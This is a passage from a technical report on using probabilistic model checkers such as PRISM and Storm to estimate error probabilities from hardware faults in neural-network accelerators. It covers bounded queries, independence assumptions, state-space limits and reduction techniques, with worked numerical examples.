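For this chain, P=?[F "error"] returns 1. Each repair brings the accelerator back to *clean*, where another upset will occur, and eventually one of these upsets causes an error. The result would still be 1 if upsets were a thousand times rarer, so a designer cannot use it to choose between two chips.

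The query needs a time bound. Hoque and colleagues use bounded operators for requirements such as recovery from a failure within 200 hours. In a discrete-time chain, the bound counts steps:

`P=? [ F<=1000000 "error" ]`

This asks for the probability of an error within a million inferences. Let xₖ(s) be the probability of reaching *error* from state s within k steps. It is always 1 for *error*, and x₀ is 0 for the other two states. Each further step applies the averaging rule once:

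xₖ₊₁(clean) = 0.999999 · xₖ(clean) + 0.000001 · xₖ(upset)

xₖ₊₁(upset) = 0.375 + 0.0625 · xₖ(clean) + 0.5625 · xₖ(upset)

The program repeats this exactly a million times, so it doesn't have to decide when the values have converged.

A hand calculation gives nearly the same result. An upset ends either in an error or in repair, and the probability that the error comes first is 0.375/(0.375 + 0.0625) = 6/7, or about 0.86. The probability that an upset leading to an error starts during a given inference is therefore 10⁻⁶ × 6/7. Over a million inferences, the probability of at least one error is about 1 − e^(−6/7), or 0.58. This approximation ignores the two or three inferences that a typical upset lasts, which hardly matter over a million inferences.

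PRISM can also calculate the 6/7 directly, with an "until" query that starts in *upset*:

`filter(state, P=? [ !"clean" U "error" ], "upset")`

A weighted count of inputs was enough for the 2020 model, but here it supplies only the 0.375. The answers to these questions also depend on whether an error or a repair comes first and on how long the accelerator runs. With three states, a short formula can still replace the model checker. Temporal logic becomes more useful when the chain also includes retries, periodic tests, spare units or a second fault during repair, because the user can add states and keep the same query.

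The chain stops at the first error, but a real accelerator would continue after a silent one. Suppose that a wrong output leaves the chain in *upset*, and that repair still follows a correct output with probability 0.1. An upset then lasts 1/0.0625 = 16 inferences and causes six wrong outputs on average. The expected number of wrong outputs in a million inferences is about six, but the probability of at least one is still 0.58. If the errors occurred independently with the same expected total, that probability would be 0.998. PRISM can compute such expected totals from numerical rewards attached to the relevant states.

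### Independence assumptions

The chain makes several assumptions about independence, and real accelerators may violate all of them.

In the model, the probability of an upset is the same in every inference, whatever happened before. Real upsets become more likely during solar storms and as the chip ages. To represent this, the chain would need states for quiet and stormy conditions or for the age of the chip.

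In the model, each inference during an upset also has a 0.375 chance of an error, independently of the previous one. This assumption holds only if successive inputs are unrelated, so it does not fit the consecutive camera frames of a self-driving car.

The model also applies the same error probability, 0.375 per inference, to every upset. Suppose instead that half of the upsets never cause an error, while the other half cause one with probability 0.75 per inference. The average is still 0.375, but only the second kind can end in an error, which it does with probability 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1), or about 0.97. Averaged over both kinds, the probability that an upset ends in an error is 0.48 instead of 0.86, and the probability of an error within a million inferences falls from 0.58 to 0.38. The model needs a separate *upset* state for each kind.

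Finally, the model gives repair a fixed chance of success after each correct inference. Accelerators that reload their weights on a schedule don't behave this way, nor do the memory-scrubbing systems described earlier. For permanent defects, "repair" means finding and replacing the chip. Meta runs tests that cover its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days (Meta, 2025). If a defect appears at a random moment and the next test finds it, the average delay is 22 to 30 days. But if the test doesn't use the data that trigger the defect, repeating it may never find the defect. A chain that gives every test the same independent chance of success would then underestimate the delay.

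### A number, a parameter or a range

A model can use a single upset rate if every plausible rate would lead to the same design decision. Otherwise, the results should show how the answer depends on the rate, as the table does for the three-state chain.

| Upset probability per inference | Probability of an error within a million inferences |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0085 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.082 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.58 |
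| 10⁻⁵ | 0.9998 |

A parameter is better when the rate depends on where or how a customer will use the chip. The designer can then calculate the highest rate that meets a requirement. For example, if at most 1% of million-inference runs may contain an error, the upset probability must stay below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. A satellite operator can compare this limit with the rate for a particular orbit.

Other probabilities can also be left as symbols. If an inference during an upset gives a wrong result with probability e, and repair follows a correct one with probability r, the upset ends in an error with probability e/(e + (1 − e)r). With e = 0.375, raising r fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.5, lowers this probability only from 0.98 to 0.55.

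A range suits a rate that has a definite value nobody has measured precisely. In this chain, more frequent upsets and a higher e always raise the probability of an error, and faster repair always lowers it, so the worst case combines the highest upset rate, the highest e and the lowest r. The error probability in that case is an upper bound even if the values change from one inference to the next, as long as they stay within their ranges. In larger models, the same change to a value may reduce errors in one state and increase them in another, so the highest and lowest error probabilities may not occur at the ends of the ranges.

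A range for the average error rate can still be misleading if a few chips cause nearly all the errors, as happens with permanent defects. Google's field data show this pattern, so a model of permanent defects needs one range for the share of defective chips and another for how often those chips produce errors.

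## How large a network can be checked exhaustively

The error probability of 0.375 in the three-state chain came from a classifier with 16 input pairs. The number of possible input combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The 2020 model, with four 4-bit inputs, has 65,536 combinations, while a TPU-sized array that takes 256 inputs of 8 bits at a time has 2²⁰⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶.

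### Counting states

Kundu and colleagues cite a limit of about 10¹⁰ states for PRISM. If each combination of input values needed one state, the model would reach this limit at about 33 input bits, enough for eight 4-bit inputs. But with five layers, each combination in the 2020 model passes through about a dozen states between the choice of inputs and the final comparison. That lowers the limit to about 29 bits, enough for seven inputs.

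In practice, the limit is usually even lower. PRISM's FAQ gives 10⁷ to 10⁸ states as normal for the default engine on a typical PC, which allows five or perhaps six inputs. It mentions 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ states only for some case studies with the engine that stores everything in decision diagrams. Each of the default engine's arrays uses 8 bytes per state, or 0.8 gigabytes for 10⁸ states and 80 gigabytes for 10¹⁰. More memory therefore helps, but each additional 4-bit input multiplies the number of states by 16.

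Storm, another established model checker, has no stated maximum model size. Its main engine stores transitions in a sparse matrix, so its memory use is roughly proportional to their number, according to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020). Storm's documentation page *Engines* recommends this engine for models of moderate size or without symmetry, and the diagram-based engine for large, regular ones.

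These limits come from memory. A simple loop over all inputs stores no states, so only time limits it. The table is for a five-layer network with as many neurons in each layer as the network has inputs, and a computer that does 10 billion multiplications per second.

| 4-bit inputs | Combinations | Time for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.001 seconds |
| 8 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 30 hours |
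| 12 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 years |

### Where decision diagrams help

A decision diagram can have far fewer nodes than there are states. Two partial inputs of the same length can share a node if they lead to the same result for every setting of the remaining bits. For example, a diagram that checks whether 2,048 bits contain an even number of ones needs at most two nodes per bit, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count. About 4,000 nodes are therefore enough to cover all 2²⁰⁴⁸ inputs.

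Multiplication is a standard example of a function without a small diagram. *Upper and lower bounds on the OBDD-width of a special integer multiplication* (Qin, 2026) reviews the known results for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers, including Woelfel's 2005 proof that the diagram needs at least 2^(n/2)/61 nodes, whatever the order of the bits. For 64-bit numbers, that is about 70 million nodes.

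The lower bound matters little for accelerators that use 8-bit numbers, because at that width it is below 1. Woelfel's upper bound guarantees a diagram of at most about 3,800 nodes for the same width. In the 2020 model, the weights are also constants, so the first layer never multiplies two unknown numbers.

The larger obstacle is that every column adds up the same inputs with different weights. The columns of the 2×2 network used earlier compute 2a + b and a + 3b. No two inputs give the same pair of sums, so before quantization the diagram has nothing to merge. The same is true of any square weight matrix that has an inverse, as most random matrices do. Quantization then makes some inputs equivalent, but without a regular pattern.

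### Keeping only the running sum

A different encoding removes the exponential growth in one case, a stuck weight bit in a single layer. In a weight-stationary array, this fault affects only one column, so the model can leave out the others. It can also process the inputs one at a time, storing only the number processed, the running sum, and the input x at the faulty cell. At the end, it adds the error, SM·x or −SM·x, to the sum and compares the quantized results with and without the error.

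With 256 inputs and unsigned 4-bit values, the sum is at most 256 × 15 × 15 = 57,600. The chain therefore needs at most about 256 × 57,601 × 16 states, or 2.4 × 10⁸, instead of 16²⁵⁶.

Two refinements reduce the number of states further. The order of addition doesn't affect the total, so the model can read the faulty cell's input last without storing it. The early sums are also smaller, since the sum after k inputs is at most 225 × k. Together, these refinements leave about 7.3 million states, which PRISM's default engine can normally handle.

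In a small example of the saving, three inputs each range from 0 to 3 and have weights 2, 1 and 1. Quantization divides the weighted sum by four and rounds down. A fault leaves the last bit of the first weight stuck at 1, which changes the weight from 2 to 3. The model reads the other two inputs first.

| Sum of the other two inputs | Input pairs with this sum | Values of the first input that cause a mismatch |
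|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1, 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |

Grouping the 16 pairs by their sum leaves only seven rows. Multiplying the number of pairs in each row by the number of failing values and adding the products gives 24 failures among 64 combinations, or 3/8, the same result an exhaustive loop would give.

The error from an accumulator fault depends on one bit of the running sum at the faulty cell. The model therefore has to add the products in the hardware's order up to that cell and then store the bit, which takes at most about 29 million states. With 8-bit inputs and weights, a weight fault takes about 2.1 × 10⁹ states. That is more than the default engine can normally handle, but a short program could process one input at a time and keep only the probabilities of the current sums, of which there are at most 16.6 million.

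*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) uses a similar property of sums to compile a neuron into a decision diagram. The neuron has integer weights and outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold. The number of nodes in the diagram is roughly proportional to n·W, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. This makes it possible to compile neurons with hundreds of inputs.

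### The second layer

The running-sum encoding relies on independent inputs, but the activations entering the second layer are not independent because they are all computed from the same original inputs.

In the 2×2 network, with all inputs equally likely, the first layer's first activation is 2 with probability 1/8, and the second is 0 with probability 5/16. These two values never occur together. For the fault that changes the top left weight from 2 to 3, the true probability of a mismatch after two layers is 9/16, or 0.56. Treating the second layer's inputs as independent gives 117/256, or 0.46.

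An exact calculation has to keep the joint distribution of all the activations. For 256 activations of 4 bits, that means up to 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations. Tracking several running sums at once involves fewer combinations, but their number grows quickly with each added neuron. If the first layer has 256 inputs and two neurons, there are up to 57,601² = 3.3 × 10⁹ pairs of sums at each step, and with three neurons there are up to about 2 × 10¹⁴ triples. The method can therefore handle a very wide input, but only if the next layer is extremely narrow.

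### Merging equivalent states

Model checkers can merge states with the same future behaviour, a technique called bisimulation minimisation or lumping. Two states are equivalent if they have the same labels and the same probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. PCTL queries have the same results on the merged model as on the original. Counting active wires in the NAND multiplexing model merged states in this way.

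The three-input example allows another one. The sums 0 and 4 have the same failing values, as do 1 and 5, and 2 and 6. Adding 4 to the sum raises both quantized results by 1, so it can't affect whether they differ. The model therefore needs only the remainder after division by four. In the network with 256 inputs, a quantizer has to divide by 4,096 to fit the largest sum into 4 bits. The 4,096 possible remainders then replace up to 57,601 sums, and the total falls to about a million states. (This doesn't work if the quantizer clips large values, because the remainder doesn't show whether a sum is over the limit.)

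According to Salmani and Derkinderen, if a random variable is independent of everything in the query, merging removes it from the model. In an accelerator, this would happen to any input whose weight in the affected column is zero.

Merging equivalent states loses no accuracy, but a program has to find them first. Holtzen and colleagues describe how Storm often does this in competitions by extracting a merged model in explicit form from a decision diagram. The diagram for the full model still has to fit in memory. A designer can avoid building that diagram by writing the smaller model directly, as in the running-sum encoding, but then has to show that it is equivalent to the original.

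### Bounds instead of exact values

Abstraction removes some information from the state and leaves its value unspecified. The result is a Markov decision process, for which PRISM or Storm can compute the lowest and highest error probabilities.

For the two-layer example, the abstract model could keep the first activation in both arrays and drop the second, which the fault doesn't affect in the first layer. If the second activation may take any value from 0 to 3, the probability of a mismatch after the second layer lies between 5/16 and 11/16, a range that includes the true value of 9/16. A designer can conclude from these bounds that the probability is below 0.7, but not whether it exceeds 0.5.

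Storm has an engine that automates this process, starting with a coarse model and adding detail until the result is conclusive. For a network whose errors depend on many small differences between sums, the refined model could become almost as large as the original.

Another Storm engine explores only the parts of the model that contribute most to the answer. This doesn't help much if all inputs are equally likely, since every combination then contributes the same amount, but it could help a great deal if most inputs are usually zero. Suppose that 16 independent 4-bit inputs are each 0 with probability 0.9. About 94 million of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations have at most four nonzero inputs, and together they have a probability of 0.983. Checking only those would determine the error probability to within 0.017.

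### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract describes what a component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. Engineers can then check each component separately and combine the guarantees.

For the stuck weight bit in the 2×2 network, a contract for the second layer could be that if both arrays receive the same activations and the activation at the faulty cell is 0, both produce the same outputs. This holds for any distribution of activations. The first layer meets the assumption with probability 5/16, so the probability of a mismatch after two layers is at most 11/16, the same upper bound that the abstraction gives.

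A soft error that affects only the first layer allows a simpler contract. All later layers work correctly, so equal first-layer activations always lead to equal outputs. The mismatch probability for the first layer, which the running-sum encoding can provide, is then an upper bound on the output mismatch probability for a network of any depth. This bound may be far too high because it ignores masking in later layers.

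In *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025) aim to use contracts for a different kind of network, the spiking neural network, whose neurons imitate biological ones by sending brief pulses. In their model, a neuron adds up incoming pulses, fires with a probability that depends on the total, and then rests for a few steps.

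Yao and colleagues checked circuits of one, two and three neurons in PRISM on a laptop. Queries took between 1 and 372 milliseconds. For two neurons that inhibit each other, PRISM confirmed in 165 milliseconds that one of them stays silent after the first 100 steps. The researchers do not report the number of states. If the rest periods match the defaults in their simulation code, one neuron's variables allow about 108,000 combinations, and three neurons' variables allow about 10¹⁵. The short times suggest that the circuits reach only a tiny fraction of these.

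The contracts are mostly future work. PRISM doesn't support them directly, so Yao and colleagues wrote ordinary PCTL queries for each complete circuit. The study therefore doesn't show that contracts make larger networks tractable. It also doesn't examine hardware faults or matrix-multiplication accelerators.

### Weighted model counting

Weighted model counting still gives an exact answer but organises the calculation differently. Rubicon, a tool by Holtzen and colleagues, builds a decision diagram of all the paths that lead to an error. Rubicon stores the probabilities separately, so the user can change them without rebuilding the diagram. For a model of 15 factories, building the diagram took about 40 seconds, and evaluating it with new probabilities took an order of magnitude less time. An accelerator designer could build one diagram per fault and use it to try many input distributions.

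This approach works best when the parts of a model are largely independent, like the factories. Rubicon was not competitive on NAND multiplexing, where the older tools benefit from symmetry. The approach is also still weak on loops and on choices without fixed probabilities. For accelerators, the main difficulty is still the arithmetic. The diagram has to distinguish inputs that lead to different sums in many columns, so changing the method of counting doesn't by itself make a wide, multi-layer network tractable.

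### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking samples paths instead of building the full chain, so memory is rarely a problem. In the 2020 model, a random path is a random input followed by fixed arithmetic, so checking the model statistically would amount to fault injection and require the same sample sizes.

*Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems* (Waddoups, Boe and colleagues, 2025) uses both exhaustive and statistical checking to study power-supply noise in a network-on-chip, a grid of routers that pass data packets between parts of a chip. Sudden changes in traffic can cause this noise. The researchers used the Modest Toolset, partly because they needed data structures such as lists to describe the routers' buffers, and PRISM lacks them.

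An exhaustive check that a 2×2 network works correctly covered 3,446,073 states. It took 10 minutes and 31 seconds and used 9.8 gigabytes of memory, or almost 3 kilobytes per state. The same check for a 3×3 network ran out of memory on a machine with 132 gigabytes. Statistical checking of the noise properties handled 8×8 networks in 5 to 21 minutes, using less than 0.6 gigabytes, at a 95% confidence level. The two methods checked different properties, so their running times aren't directly comparable, but statistical checking clearly used less memory.

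Waddoups and colleagues also had to remove states that exist only in the model. Their language lets parallel components act in any order, whereas real routers update together on a clock signal. Without extra synchronisation, a model of 16 MAC units could pass through up to 2¹⁶ intermediate states in a single cycle, one for each possible set of already updated units. The 2020 model avoids this by calculating a whole layer in one step. Waddoups and colleagues also collapsed chains of moves with probability 1. Doing the same in the 2020 model would remove most of the dozen states per input combination, but would not reduce the number of combinations. Their study, like the one on spiking neurons, does not analyse faults in a matrix-multiplication accelerator.

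Statistical checking also allows more realistic timing, because a simulation can draw times directly from the required distribution. Strnadel's *On Dependability Assessment of Fault Tolerant Systems* uses UPPAAL SMC to model several permanent and transient faults at once. In one example, a transient fault arrives at a random time between 0 and 100 units and lasts for up to 200. An ordinary continuous-time Markov chain can only approximate such uniform distributions. PRISM's advice for approximating a fixed delay is to add more states, and in one case 1,000 stages reproduce the delay closely but make the model about 1,000 times larger.
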